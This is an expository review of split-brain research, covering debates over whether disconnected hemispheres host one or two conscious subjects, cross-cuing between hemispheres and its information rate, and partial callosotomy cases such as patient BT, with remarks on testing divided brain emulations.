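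*Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (Gazzaniga, 1987) reports that the right hemispheres of the vast majority of split-brain patients showed little cognitive capacity. Researchers therefore select the few patients whose right hemispheres respond well, and the best evidence for a second conscious hemisphere comes from them.

P.S. also answered one question at a time. His answers suggest that his right hemisphere was sometimes conscious, but they do not show that both hemispheres were conscious at the same moment. Tasks that occupy both hemispheres at once are more useful for testing that.

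In visual search, split-brain patients find a target about twice as fast when the items are spread over both visual fields than when they are all in one. Luck, Hillyard and Mangun (1989), in *Independent hemispheric attentional systems mediate visual search in split-brain patients*, took this as a sign that each hemisphere searches its own half. The hemispheres may also search differently. According to *Guided Visual Search Is a Left-Hemisphere Process in Split-Brain Patients*, only the left hemisphere could limit its search to the relevant items in three patients, even when the right hemisphere was faster.

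The other is the memory task in which patients did better than people with intact brains. Gazzaniga's account involves only one patient, J.W., and two controls. A grid of nine cells appeared on each side of the screen. In both grids at the same time, an X moved through four cells, staying in each for 150 milliseconds with half a second between steps. The two X's followed the same path on half of the trials and different paths on the rest. After 1.5 seconds, a new sequence appeared on one side, and the person said whether it matched the earlier one on that side. When the paths differed, the controls did no better than chance. J.W. did equally well whether they differed or not.

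J.W. must have stored two different sequences at once. But this does not establish separate experience, because people with intact brains also have partly separate memory for each side.

### Whether all of this could be unconscious

The neurophysiologist John Eccles thought the right hemisphere was an automaton. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, cites him among those who restricted consciousness to the hemisphere that produces language. Bayne objects that this standard would also deny consciousness to infants who cannot yet talk and to people who have lost language through brain damage. It would not exclude every right hemisphere either, because some patients can produce some speech with theirs.

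A better argument for the automaton view does not depend on language. Joe Gottlieb, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, argues that people routinely underestimate how much unconscious processing can do. If unconscious states can cause sophisticated behaviour, a correct choice with the left hand is weak evidence of experience.

The usual comparison is blindsight, in which people guess correctly about things in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing. Lövgren recounts a case in which a thirsty patient could say where an object was in his blind area but did not reach for it, even though it was a glass of water. The split-brain patient in Sperry's experiment does much more with the word "key". She connects it to a kind of object, works out what that object should feel like and finds it among alternatives.

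The comparison with blindsight fits a patient who only points to where a dot appeared, but it fits P.S. poorly because he composed answers about himself without being given options. The automaton view is therefore hard to defend for him, and rather hard to defend for the two patients who recognized themselves and their families. It could still be true of the many patients whose right hemispheres do little in tests.

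Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that makes up explanations for what the person does, including actions that began elsewhere in the brain. Sperry's patient may have been doing something similar when she said that the key in her left hand was a ring. If a person's sense of being a self with reasons comes from the interpreter, a right hemisphere without one might have experiences but little or no sense of self. The case of P.S. is again hard to reconcile with this, since his right hemisphere could spell his name and an ambition.

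The interpreter also makes spoken reports weaker evidence, because patients would explain the left hand's choice as their own whether an automaton or a second subject had made it. This affects the argument, mentioned by de Haan and colleagues, that a conscious right hemisphere would surely have made itself known by now. A second subject in the same body would answer to the same name and see the same face in the mirror, so it might not realize that it was a separate subject.

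### One stream that switches sides

Bayne accepts that either hemisphere can support consciousness but denies that both normally do so at once. In his "switch model", the patient has a single stream of consciousness whose contents come from the left hemisphere at one moment and from the right at another. The patient in the key-ring experiment may be conscious of "ring" and then of "key", but never of both together. If the model is right, her consciousness is unified at every moment.

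The main evidence comes from the psychologist Jerre Levy, who showed patients pictures made of two different halves joined down the middle, such as half of one face and half of another. On the vast majority of trials, the patient gave only one response, and nothing in their words or expression suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Patients tended to respond to the right half when asked to name the picture aloud and to the left half when asked to match it by appearance. Levy at first thought that each hemisphere had consciously seen its own half, but she changed her mind because two separate perceptions should have produced some conflict.

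Other results suggest the same. In a study by Evelyn Teng and Sperry, six patients could report items on either side alone but missed many when items appeared on both sides. In *Fate of neglected targets*, Reuter-Lorenz, Nozawa and colleagues (1995) found that J.W.'s accuracy in reporting targets on the left fell by 34 per cent when a target also appeared on the right.

Attention also seems to be shared in some tasks. Gazzaniga showed J.W. arrows that indicated where a digit would appear. When the arrows in the two visual fields pointed to opposite places, his response times were close to those with no useful cue, so his hemispheres apparently could not prepare for two places at once. In another experiment, one hemisphere remembered three shapes better when the other had only a single repeated shape to remember. Bayne takes such results as support for switching, but they are also consistent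 with two subjects that depend on the same limited resources.

If consciousness switches between the hemispheres, it is odd that split-brain patients rarely mention it. Bayne suggests that they may rely on the left hemisphere most of the time, and that the operation may also damage their ability to notice a switch. He compares them to people who ignore the left side of space after brain damage. Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked such people to describe Milan's cathedral square as if they were standing with their backs to the cathedral, and the patients left out the buildings on their left. When they then imagined facing the cathedral from the opposite end of the square, they named the buildings they had just omitted and left out the others, without seeming to notice the inconsistency.

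Tasks that occupy both sides at once are the hardest test for the switch model. In J.W.'s memory task, a new pair of X's appeared every 650 milliseconds. To see both sequences consciously, a single stream would have had to cover both sides within each interval, four times in a row. That may be possible if a trace of each X lasts long enough. But the controls, who could see both sides together, performed at chance, so rapid switching would have to work much better than normal vision.

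Bayne could reply that one hemisphere stored its sequence unconsciously and that the patient became conscious of it only when the test sequence appeared. The 1.5-second pause would leave time for this. Visual search could likewise run unconsciously on one side until it found the target. The results therefore do not refute the switch model. But Bayne rejects the automaton view partly because the right hemisphere can do such complex things, and that argument becomes weaker the more he says a hemisphere can do while temporarily unconscious.

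*Fate of neglected targets* reports that J.W.'s simple reactions were unusually fast when there were targets on both sides, even though he reported the left one less often. The targets he failed to report apparently still affected his responses. The paper explains this by proposing that the disconnected hemispheres compete to respond, which would also account for some of the silence in Levy's experiments without any switching of consciousness.

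Lövgren has a more general objection. The patient can use both "key" and "ring" to guide sensible action, which we would normally take as grounds for saying that she experiences both, so Bayne has to explain why it isn't enough here. He could answer that she experiences both, but a moment apart. Lövgren replies that experiences can be felt together even when the brain events behind them are not quite simultaneous, so two experiences in close succession that are not felt together could still count as disunified.

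The switch model also depends on what the surgeon leaves intact. Bayne thinks that the cortex contributes to consciousness only together with systems beneath it, centred on the thalamus, which the operation does not divide. On his account, these systems keep consciousness continuous as its contents switch between hemispheres. An emulation cut straight down the middle would not have these shared systems, so even if Bayne is right about patients, his model would give no reason to expect the emulation to have a single stream of consciousness.

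### Two subjects who make up one person

Elizabeth Schechter's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* (2018) is the fullest defence of the view that a split-brain patient has two conscious subjects. Schechter argues that the patient contains two perspectives, two agents and two thinkers, but is still one person. The first premise is that each hemisphere can support conscious experience. The second, in Gottlieb's summary, is that the experiences on the two sides do not form one perspective, because the patient cannot report them or reason from them jointly. Schechter distinguishes subjects by their perspectives, and so concludes that there are two.

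On her account, personhood requires a kind of self-consciousness that neither subject has on its own. Neither recognizes the other or can tell itself apart from it, and both identify with the same human being. Her view can therefore explain why patients say they feel like one person and have noticed nobody else. It also fits the simultaneous tasks well, because two subjects could search or remember at the same time.

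Her view avoids a problem that Bayne raises for the view that one subject has two streams of consciousness. Defenders of that view often explain the patient's coordinated daily life by saying that both streams contain much the same experiences, since both hemispheres soon see the whole room. Bayne doubts that one subject could have two identical experiences at once, because the subject could not tell from the experiences that there were two. This problem doesn't arise if each stream belongs to a different subject, just as it doesn't arise when two people see the same room.

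Bayne's further objection does apply to Schechter. Even if both hemispheres see the same room, they would presumably differ in their thoughts, feelings and intentions, and these differences should show up as conflict. Charles Marks and Michael Tye tried to avoid this objection by proposing that there are two streams only during experiments. But the brain's wiring does not change when a patient walks into a laboratory, so it is unclear why the number of streams would change.

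Schechter's main difficulty is inferring separate experience from failed access, a step Gottlieb calls highly contentious. Bayne gives examples of people with intact brains in whom information reaches one kind of behaviour but not another, and nobody concludes that these people contain two subjects. Three-year-olds sorting cards often keep using an old rule after the experimenter changes it, even though they can say what the new rule is. In another experiment, people had to press one key if they saw a certain letter and a different key if they did not. When the letter was hard to see and they had to hurry, they pressed the correct key and then apologized for making a mistake.

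These lapses are brief, though, while a split-brain patient's failure is systematic. Lövgren points out that the patient cannot overcome it by shifting attention. Bayne himself thinks that a failure of joint access is usually a good sign that two experiences are not felt together. He also accepts that the patients are unlike Sperling's subjects, who knew they had seen more letters than they could report.

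Schechter holds a minority position. She writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) that most philosophers seem to have resisted the idea of two minds, partly because the patient appears to be one person and partly because of the moral and legal consequences. Gottlieb puts the probability that split-brain patients contain more than one subject at 0.1 or less. His figure depends heavily on a starting assumption that each animal contains one subject, which would not help estimate the number of subjects in an emulation.

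### Answers between one and two

Information that crosses between the hemispheres in some combinations but not others could support Michael Lockwood's partial unity model. Bayne describes the patient N.G., who could match a pattern felt with her left hand to one seen on the right, but not a pattern felt with her right hand to one seen on the left. She could presumably match touch and sight on the same side. So what her left hand felt was linked to what she saw on either side, but what her right hand felt was linked only to what she saw on the right. If her experiences followed the same pattern, some would each be felt together with a third experience but not with each other.

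Even Lockwood has doubted whether partial unity is coherent. Bayne notes that we cannot imagine being a bat either, but we can at least make sense of the idea that there is something it is like to be one. He thinks we struggle to do even that for partial unity. Patterns like N.G.'s also do not require partial unity. Both hemispheres may receive some information from the left hand, in which case each of two subjects could have its own experience of the touch.

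Thomas Nagel concluded in 1971 that split-brain patients may have no whole number of minds, for reasons the philosopher Luke Roelofs explains on the blog iCog. Outside the laboratory, a patient's behaviour is so well integrated that it seems wrong to deny that it comes from one person. But if the patient has two minds, it is hard to see why everyone else doesn't also have two, which normally run in such perfect parallel that nobody notices. A surgeon could also cut the connections between vision, hearing and speech within one hemisphere, so the count might not stop at two. Nagel thought that our ordinary idea of a single person does not fit these cases.

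This explains why every count seems to leave something out, but it tells us little about what the patient experiences. De Haan and colleagues mention the possibility that having a first-person perspective is a matter of degree, so that a brain could contain something like one and a half perspectives. It is hard to know what having half a perspective would be like. They also suggest that there may be one subject throughout who sometimes feels detached from what the body does, as people with depersonalization do.

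Roelofs accepts the consequence that Nagel wanted to avoid. On this view, both hemispheres are conscious, and the whole brain is also conscious because of their experiences and the relations between them. Each hemisphere is in turn made of smaller conscious parts. Split-brain surgery makes the whole less unified, but there is no further fact about whether the correct count is one or two. We already think this way about most objects, accepting, for example, that a brain is both one thing and billions of neurons.

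Minds do not seem to work like this. If you feel a pain and a part of your brain also feels it, there appear to be two sufferers, and it is unclear how several sets of experiences could combine into those of a larger subject. Roelofs attributes our resistance to human psychology and thinks philosophers should learn to overcome it. Even if that is right, the view implies that every intact brain contains many subjects, and so would an ordinary emulation, whether or not its hemispheres were ever disconnected.

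### What two theories of consciousness predict

According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central workspace, mainly in the frontal areas, broadcasts it to many other brain systems. Each hemisphere has its own prefrontal hub for this. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the theory seems to imply two conscious agents after a complete cut, although it isn't very explicit about split-brain patients. Integrated information theory also implies two conscious agents. *Hemispheric disparity theory* argues that each hemisphere has the structures that current models require for consciousness.

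Patients' behaviour doesn't always divide as neatly as two workspaces would suggest. In some of Levy's experiments, the patient's hands agreed with each other but not with what the patient said. A defender of two workspaces can explain this by saying that one hemisphere was controlling both hands, but Bayne objects that such explanations become more ad hoc with each new exception.

Recurrent processing theory separates consciousness from attention and report, and allows a normal mind to contain "islands" of conscious information that the brain has not integrated. Supporting evidence includes experiments in which people follow several moving objects on both sides of a screen. Each hemisphere independently tracks the objects on one side, yet the person seems to experience all of them. If a mind can be unified without integrating its information, it could remain unified after the callosum is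 cut.

This shows that two experiences could belong to one subject without joint access, but it does not explain what would make them do so. In the tracking experiments, we rely on reports of seeing both sides from people whose callosum is intact. Recurrent processing theory would allow a divided emulation to have a single subject, but we would need a further principle to establish that it had one.

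### Tests that could separate the views

In 2020, de Haan and colleagues proposed asking each hemisphere to choose freely among four options. The patient would signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, without speaking or moving, and researchers would try to read it from brain activity in each hemisphere separately. Because the patient doesn't move, this method avoids the problem of a hemisphere controlling the arm on its own side. Other researchers have already used imagery to communicate with patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state.

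Two independent choosers with no favourites would agree on about a quarter of the trials. Frequent disagreement would count against the view that a single subject makes all the patient's conscious decisions. On the switch model, we would more naturally expect a conscious choice on only one side at a time. Near-constant agreement would support a single decision-maker, but only if researchers could rule out shared habits and signals between the hemispheres. P.S.'s hemispheres agreed on most words in his second rating test, presumably because they shared a life history.

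Even a clear result would not rule out some views. Partial unity allows the two sides to share some experiences and still make different choices, and Roelofs could accept any pattern of choices. Someone who thinks the right hemisphere is an automaton could say that its choice was unconscious. The test would be easier to run on an emulation, because researchers could read the activity of every simulated neuron on both sides, but the same disagreements about interpretation would remain.

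Another proposal uses the P300, an electrical brain response to a target that may reflect conscious processing. Marta Kutas and colleagues found that split-brain patients had a smaller P300 when targets appeared on both sides at once than when only one appeared. De Haan and colleagues see this as a hint that some conscious processing is integrated. If the two hemispheres showed separate signs of unconscious processing but shared a P300, that would favour one subject. But two subjects competing for the same resources could also produce a smaller response, so the reduction alone cannot settle whether there is one subject or two.

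A different test could help show whether the right hemisphere is fully conscious. In the original version, people hear three high tones followed by a low one. The change of tone produces a P300-type response even when consciousness is reduced. After many repetitions, four high tones in a row break the larger pattern, and only people whose consciousness is unimpaired respond to that. If a disconnected right hemisphere also responded, the automaton view would be harder to defend. A lack of response would be less conclusive, because the hemisphere might be conscious but unable to keep track of the pattern.

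Two later studies with split-brain patients measured whether information crosses between the hemispheres, rather than trying to get a separate choice from each. Pinto and colleagues concluded that DDC's conscious mind was still unified, because he could integrate visual information deliberately even though automatic integration had failed. Bekir and colleagues found no behavioural evidence of unified motor control in their patients with complete cuts. Their results strengthen Schechter's claim that the two sides lack joint access, but do not test her inference from separate access to separate subjects.

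## Cross-cuing: how separated hemispheres signal through the body and surroundings

Some split-brain patients who cannot name a pencil in their left hand will jab themselves with it and then say what it is. Painful signals from one hand reach both hemispheres, so the jab gives the speaking left hemisphere a clue that a light touch does not. This is cross-cuing, in which one hemisphere informs the other by signals outside the cut connections. Downey (2017), in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness*, takes the example from the surgeon Joseph Bogen, who saw several patients do the same sort of thing, although the patients rarely if ever met.

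A cue works only if the other hemisphere can interpret it. Four months after surgery, patient R.M. could not name an ashtray in his left hand until he struck the table with it and heard the sound. But when he held a watch to his left ear, he still called it a pencil.

Monkeys do this too. In the 1960s, Michael Gazzaniga had split-brain monkeys that succeeded at tasks they should have failed, and he suspected that they were tilting their heads to pass information between hemispheres. When he used a device to hold their heads still, their performance dropped sharply.

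### Counting until a number stands out

The clearest human demonstration is an experiment that Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard published in 1971, which Volz and colleagues describe. Patients had to say aloud which of two digits had appeared on the left of the screen. Two patients, L.B. and C.C., could do this, but they answered 200 to 300 milliseconds later than when the digit appeared on the right, where the speaking hemisphere received it directly.

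L.B. could also name the digit when it was one of eight possibilities, 2 to 9, but his response time increased linearly with the digit's value. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

If this was cross-cuing, the left hemisphere went through the possible answers in order, and the right hemisphere only had to react once, when the count reached the digit it had seen. The timing of that reaction identified the digit, so the right hemisphere did not have to send a number. This would also explain why a 9 took longer than a 3.

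It is unclear how the reaction crossed. Volz and colleagues say it could have crossed through a tiny muscle movement or a signal inside the brain, below the cortex. It may also not have crossed at all. Johnson (1980) found that L.B. could name two items flashed on opposite sides but could not compare them, and thought that naming items on the left probably involved speech from the right hemisphere. If so, L.B.'s right hemisphere might itself have been counting until it reached a word that it could not produce directly.

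According to de Haan and colleagues, Donald and Valerie MacKay trained J.W. to play a version of "20 questions" between his hemispheres. They flashed a digit on the left, and his left hemisphere guessed a number aloud. His left hand, controlled by the right hemisphere, then pointed up if the digit was higher or down if it was lower, and he guessed again until he said the correct digit.

This looks like a conversation between two agents, only one of which knows the answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest instead that a single person knows the digit but has trouble saying it, and the game helps him find the word. The MacKays saw no sign that the two sides had separate goals or priorities, but the game gave both sides the same goal, so it was a poor test of this.

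### How much the channel can carry

A choice among eight digits takes three bits, so L.B.'s counting transferred up to three bits each time, if he was always right.

The rate depends on how fast he counted. If he started at 2 and counted two numbers per second, he would reach the digit in 2.25 seconds on average, a rate of about 1.3 bits per second. At five numbers per second, he would reach it in 0.9 seconds on average, or about 3.3 bits per second. If seeing the digit and speaking took another second, the two rates would fall to about 0.9 and 1.6, close to Pinto's guess of one bit per second in the University of Amsterdam press release.

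Measurements taken from the same patient more than thirty years after his operation are lower. Forster and Corballis (1999), in *Interhemispheric transfer of colour and shape information*, flashed coloured discs on one side and had L.B. press a key for the colour with one hand. They calculated how much information his choices carried about the colours. The approximate rates below are those amounts divided by his median response times for correct answers, for trials where the disc was on the side opposite the hand.

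| Task and hand | Correct | Bits per trial | Response time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two colours, left hand | 73% | 0.17 | 0.95 s | 0.2 |
| Two colours, right hand | 84% | 0.41 | 0.90 s | 0.5 |
| Three colours, left hand | 54% | 0.24 | 1.15 s | 0.2 |
| Three colours, right hand | 75% | 0.69 | 1.04 s | 0.7 |

These rates include all information transferred by any route, and they are calculated over the whole response time, including the time to see the disc and press the key. Pinto's guess therefore seems about the right size, at least for L.B. A few bits are enough to choose from a short list that both hemispheres already know, but far too few to send a picture.

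Forster and Corballis also saw L.B. use what looked like a cue. He often stared at the hand that was about to respond, as if the hemisphere that had seen the colour were directing his eyes to the correct finger. Some of his correct answers took up to five seconds, while none of his wrong answers took longer than 2.3 seconds. So the researchers covered his hands and the keyboard and repeated the three-colour task. Accuracy with his left hand fell from 54 to 36 per cent, which was no better than chance, but accuracy with his right hand stayed at 75 per cent.

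The left hand's errors followed a pattern, though. L.B. pressed "blue" on 9 of the 12 trials with a green disc and "green" on 9 of the 12 with a red one. His choices carried more information about the colours than before, 0.44 bits instead of 0.24, even though the labels were wrong. Covering his hands had apparently removed one channel and revealed another, which carried a crude distinction between long and short wavelengths of light. Forster and Corballis suspect that this second channel runs below the cortex.

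### The dispute over unified control

Pinto's group found that split-brain patients could respond to stimuli on either side of the visual field with either hand or in words. Volz and Gazzaniga replied in 2017 that cross-cuing might explain this without assuming that each patient is a single conscious agent. Rosen follows the exchange through three further letters to the journal *Brain*.

In their original paper, Pinto's group had already argued against cuing on four grounds. They thought cuing could carry only one bit of information, too little for the answers the patient gave. The patient was better at some tasks on the left and at others on the right, which suggested that the hemispheres were not sharing what they saw. The set-up kept his hands from touching. And when he responded to a coloured circle, he was not significantly slower with the hand on the opposite side from the circle.

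Cuing does not need the hands, so the argument about them is weak. Volz and Gazzaniga pointed out that the eye-tracker monitored the patient's gaze when the stimulus appeared but not while he answered. If he glanced to the left, both hemispheres could register the movement, and the speaking one would know where the stimulus had been.

Cross-cuing could also explain the difference between the two sides of the visual field. If the right hemisphere matched a picture to a sample itself and then cued only its choice, the patient would do better with pictures on the left regardless of how he responded, as Pinto's group found. Forster and Corballis make a similar distinction for L.B., who could often give correct two-choice answers about items on one side but could not compare items across the midline. They think a decision about how to respond probably crossed between the hemispheres, rather than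 the image.

Volz and colleagues predicted that cuing would carry a stimulus's location but not its identity, because a small eye movement can mark a place but an object is harder to encode. The two camps disagree about whether the patient's results fit this prediction. But L.B. could apparently pass on a digit's identity when he knew the eight possibilities, so the distinction between location and identity may matter less than the number of possible answers and whether the hemispheres share a code for them.

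The reaction times are harder to explain by cuing. Volz and colleagues reply that patients have had years to practise, and that anyone who walks or drives needs both hemispheres to learn quickly about an obstacle on one side. But after more than three decades of practice, L.B. was still 132 milliseconds slower in the two-colour task when the disc and the hand were on opposite sides. He was also sluggish and slurred his speech slightly when tested, so he may have had a new left-hemisphere problem. Same-side control of the hand is a simpler explanation for the missing delay in Pinto's patient, though not for his spoken answers.

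In their reply, *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017), Pinto's group accepted that transfer below the cortex was a more likely alternative than cuing. They also complained that nobody had defined cuing clearly, and Volz and colleagues agreed. If any movement too small to see counts as a cue, the hypothesis is very hard to refute. Volz and colleagues suggest testing it by recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout the experiment, or by measuring each hemisphere's activity during the task. Until someone does this, cuing remains a plausible part of the explanation for Pinto's results.

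### Why two halves can look connected when they are not

Brain scans cannot settle the matter by showing that the hemispheres are active together, because activity in two regions can rise and fall together over time (functional connectivity) without the regions exchanging anything.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six with a complete cut of the corpus callosum and two with a partial one. The patients rested and then watched films for 15 minutes. In earlier scans at rest, a complete cut had removed most of the usual functional connectivity between the hemispheres, though some networks for sensation and movement still appeared connected. During the films, connectivity between the hemispheres increased well beyond those networks. The conference abstract does not give the size of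 the increase or report separately on the two patients with partial cuts, who still had some callosal fibres.

This is probably because both hemispheres were following the same film. Suppose the film accounts for half of the variation in activity in a region on the left and in its counterpart on the right, and the other influences on the two regions are independent. The correlation between the regions will be 0.5, even if no signal passes between them. Two people watching the film separately would show the same kind of correlation.

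In daily life, both hemispheres hear the same voices, and a small turn of the head lets both see the same room, so their reactions will often agree because of this shared input. A cue, by contrast, carries information that one hemisphere has and the other lacks. To distinguish cuing from shared input, an experimenter has to give the hemispheres different information, or change the activity of one, and see whether the other responds.

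### Whether an outside channel could make one subject

Susan Hurley, who also took partial unity seriously, argued that signals outside the brain could in principle unify consciousness. She imagined someone born without a corpus callosum who had always used head movements to get information to both hemispheres. She saw no principled reason to treat these movements differently from a callosum just because they happen outside the skull, provided they do the same job.

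Hurley did not think all cross-cuing had this effect. If a patient tilts her head on purpose to inform the other hemisphere, that suggests two centres of consciousness working together. If the tilt is automatic and she does not notice it, it can be part of how a single subject works. By this standard, a patient might have two subjects just after surgery and one after years of practice.

Downey argues that cross-cuing really happens. He treats it as a skill that is deliberate at first and becomes automatic, like driving. The patient N.G. seems to have been at an early stage of learning it. Partway through a test, she began to pause and point her chin at her choice before pointing with her hand. When the experimenters asked her to keep her head still, she stopped at once.

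Downey's account could also explain how consciousness might divide only during experiments, as Charles Marks and Michael Tye proposed, even though the brain's wiring stays the same. If the unity of consciousness depends partly on eye and head movements, then a flash too short for the patient to look at prevents some of the movements that maintain it. Thomas Nagel objected, however, that patients act largely as one person even during the experiments. Downey would have to say that the flash removes only a few items from an otherwise unified experience, which raises the puzzle of partial unity again.

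A stronger reason for doubt is that Downey defines consciousness by what information can do, such as guide action and support verbal report. His argument is therefore about access unity and does not show that experiences on the two sides are felt together. The automatic nature of the cues also adds little support, because dance partners respond to each other's weight without thinking about it and are still two people.

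Schechter distinguishes direct from indirect interaction between the hemispheres to argue that a split-brain patient has two thinkers. The interaction is indirect when one hemisphere has to move the body and the other has to perceive the movement, much as two people communicate.

The channel's low capacity also counts against Hurley's argument as applied to real patients. A turn of the head can show both hemispheres a whole room, but two people can share a view in the same way. One hemisphere's memories and intentions can reach the other only as cues, at perhaps a bit per second. The movements therefore replace only a small part of what the callosum does. Hurley's imaginary person might have a much better channel, which would make the argument harder to resist.

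### Two halves of an emulation with one simulated body

If a designer cuts every simulated connection between the two halves of an emulation but leaves both attached to the same simulated body, the halves can still affect each other through that body. When one half moves the eyes, the other receives a different image, and it may also feel the first half tense the throat. The emulation could walk around, hold a conversation and point to objects on either side, so an observer might wrongly conclude that the connections were still working.

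A behavioural test of the link therefore has to block the body as a channel. Holding the simulated head and eyes still would help, but L.B.'s hands show how easy it is to miss a route. Recording the body's signals in advance and playing them to each half would be safer, because nothing one half did could then change what the other sensed. The experimenter would send the digit only to the right half and read the left half's answer from its motor signals. If the left half could still name the digit more often than chance, information would be crossing by some other route.

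Researchers could also use an emulation to distinguish cuing from transfer below the cortex, which are hard to tell apart in patients. They could run the same test with the connections below the cortex intact or cut, and with the body live or replaced by a recording. If spoken answers about the left side continued with the recording but not with the cut, that would favour transfer below the cortex, and the reverse would favour cuing.

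Such tests measure what crosses between the halves, which doesn't settle how many subjects there are. If Hurley is right that automatic signals through the body can help make one subject, replacing the body with a recording could itself divide the emulation. A failure would not show that there were two subjects before the test.

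## Partial callosotomy: how few fibres are enough

BT, one of the German patients, had his operation at 22. The surgeon intended to cut his whole corpus callosum but stopped near the end because a nearby artery was becoming congested, which put BT at risk. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that the surgeon left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, in the splenium. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about 90 per cent of the callosum was lost.

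When Bekir and colleagues began giving the new patients simple bedside tests, BT was unusual in showing no sign of a disconnection syndrome. They did not yet know why, and looked closely at his scan and the surgeon's report only afterwards. Because they had not expected him to do well, wishful scoring is unlikely to explain the first results.

BT had lost all of his callosum in front of the splenium. On the standard map of the callosum, this implies that his hemispheres should have been able to share what he saw but not what he felt by touch. *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy* (Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga, 2000) assigns vision to the splenium, hearing to the part just in front of it, and touch and movement to regions further forward.

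### BT and three patients with complete cuts

Bekir's team compared BT with three patients whose callosum was completely cut, NR, TJ and LJ. In the vision test, the patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up on one side. In a second version, the experimenter held up fingers on both sides, and the patient said whether the numbers matched.

To test touch, the experimenter lightly touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. Patients also named objects by feel, copied patterns with coloured blocks, and made gestures such as a thumbs up on spoken command. A dash in the table means no score.

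| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| Counting fingers on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Comparing fingers on both sides | 9/10 | 4/10 | – | 2/4 |
| Locating touch on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locating touch on the other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Naming objects in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
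| Naming objects in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Block patterns, left hand | 8/8 | 8/8 | 5/6 | – |
| Block patterns, right hand | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/2 | – |
| Gestures on command, right hand | 6/6 | 6/6 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Gestures on command, left hand | 6/6 | 5/6 | 4/12 | 0/3 |

The touch results are the most informative because each patient could locate touches within one hand. TJ did so on all 26 trials but matched a touch to the other hand on only 4 of 30, where guessing would give 7 or 8. BT made no mistakes in either condition. When TJ had to name an object in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing, so the experimenters stopped after one attempt. She had not lost feeling in that hand, because she located every touch on it.

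TJ could not arrange the blocks into a simple square with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly. Her explanation may have come from the left hemisphere's "interpreter", though this is only one episode.

There were few trials because patients got tired and the experimenters stopped some tasks early to spare them frustration. Still, BT's perfect score on ten trials is enough to show that information about touch was crossing. Someone guessing among five fingers would get all ten right about once in ten million attempts. But the score cannot rule out a mild deficit, because a patient who was right 75 per cent of the time would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

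The other patients' failures are less certain when a test had very few items. Bekir and colleagues took a score above chance as the sign that information had crossed. NR named three of five objects in his left hand, just short of the cut-off, while BT named four and passed. If NR did not know which objects to expect, guessing would rarely give even one correct name, so some information probably crossed in his case too. NR also did the block patterns perfectly with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

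### BT's brain at rest

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same contrast in brain activity. The study used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, to measure functional connectivity in six patients at rest, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. Four of the patients had complete cuts. The other two were BT and a patient who, according to Petrova, had kept about 62 per cent of the callosum.

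After a complete cut, connectivity between the hemispheres was much lower, and networks that normally span both sides were largely confined to one. In the two patients with spared fibres, connectivity was close to that of the healthy group. This was also true of BT's networks for attention and higher-order thought, though the surgeon should have cut most of the callosal fibres that directly link their two sides. The overall activity of his two hemispheres also rose and fell together from moment to moment, as it does in healthy people.

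Shared input can produce correlated activity, as Santander and colleagues argued in their later study with films. This is unlikely to explain BT's results, because the patients with complete cuts were also scanned at rest and did not show the same connectivity. Connections below the cortex cannot explain his results alone either, since all these patients kept them. The remnant of the splenium is the obvious difference, but a single case cannot rule out something else unusual about his brain.

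A small group of fibres at the back of the callosum could connect the front of the two hemispheres if signals travelled to the back of one hemisphere, crossed, and travelled forwards in the other. Michael Miller, one of the researchers, told Fernandez that the scans contained evidence of "unusual routing" of this kind. Bekir and colleagues add that some fibres in the splenium reach the temporal lobes, so the signals that cross may carry something more abstract than raw sensation, such as the concept of a spoon.

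### Six years of adaptation or enough fibres

BT was first tested about six years after his operation, and his brain may have learned to use the remnant in that time. Gail Risse and others tested earlier patients who had kept only a third of the splenium, and these patients did worse. According to Funnell and colleagues, only visual information crossed between their hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues report that these tests took place two to six months after surgery.

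Patient J.Kn. had the same pattern. Gazzaniga (1988), in *Interhemispheric Integration*, explains that researchers had presumed his callosum was completely cut until a scan showed an intact splenium. He could transfer visual but not tactile information, as the standard map implies. Gazzaniga later told Bekir's team that J.Kn. was probably tested within a year of surgery.

Two other results suggest that lost functions can return. *Partial section of the corpus callosum* (1989) describes a 30-year-old woman whose surgeon cut the back half of her callosum to remove a tangle of abnormal blood vessels. Her initial signs of disconnection disappeared within the eight months of follow-up. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues found that connectivity between the hemispheres recovered in rats after a partial cut, and they attribute this to reorganization within each hemisphere (*Restoration of Interhemispheric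 Resting-state fMRI Connectivity after Patrial Corpus Callosotomy*). Signals would then reach the surviving fibres by new routes, without any fibres regrowing across the cut.

The best evidence from before and after surgery is less encouraging. In *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity*, Roland, Snyder and colleagues (2017) scanned 22 children and adolescents with severe epilepsy before a callosotomy and one day after. In the 16 who had a complete cut, connectivity between matching areas of the two hemispheres fell almost to zero in the frontal and parietal association areas, which combine several kinds of information. Some connectivity remained in the primary areas for vision, touch and movement.

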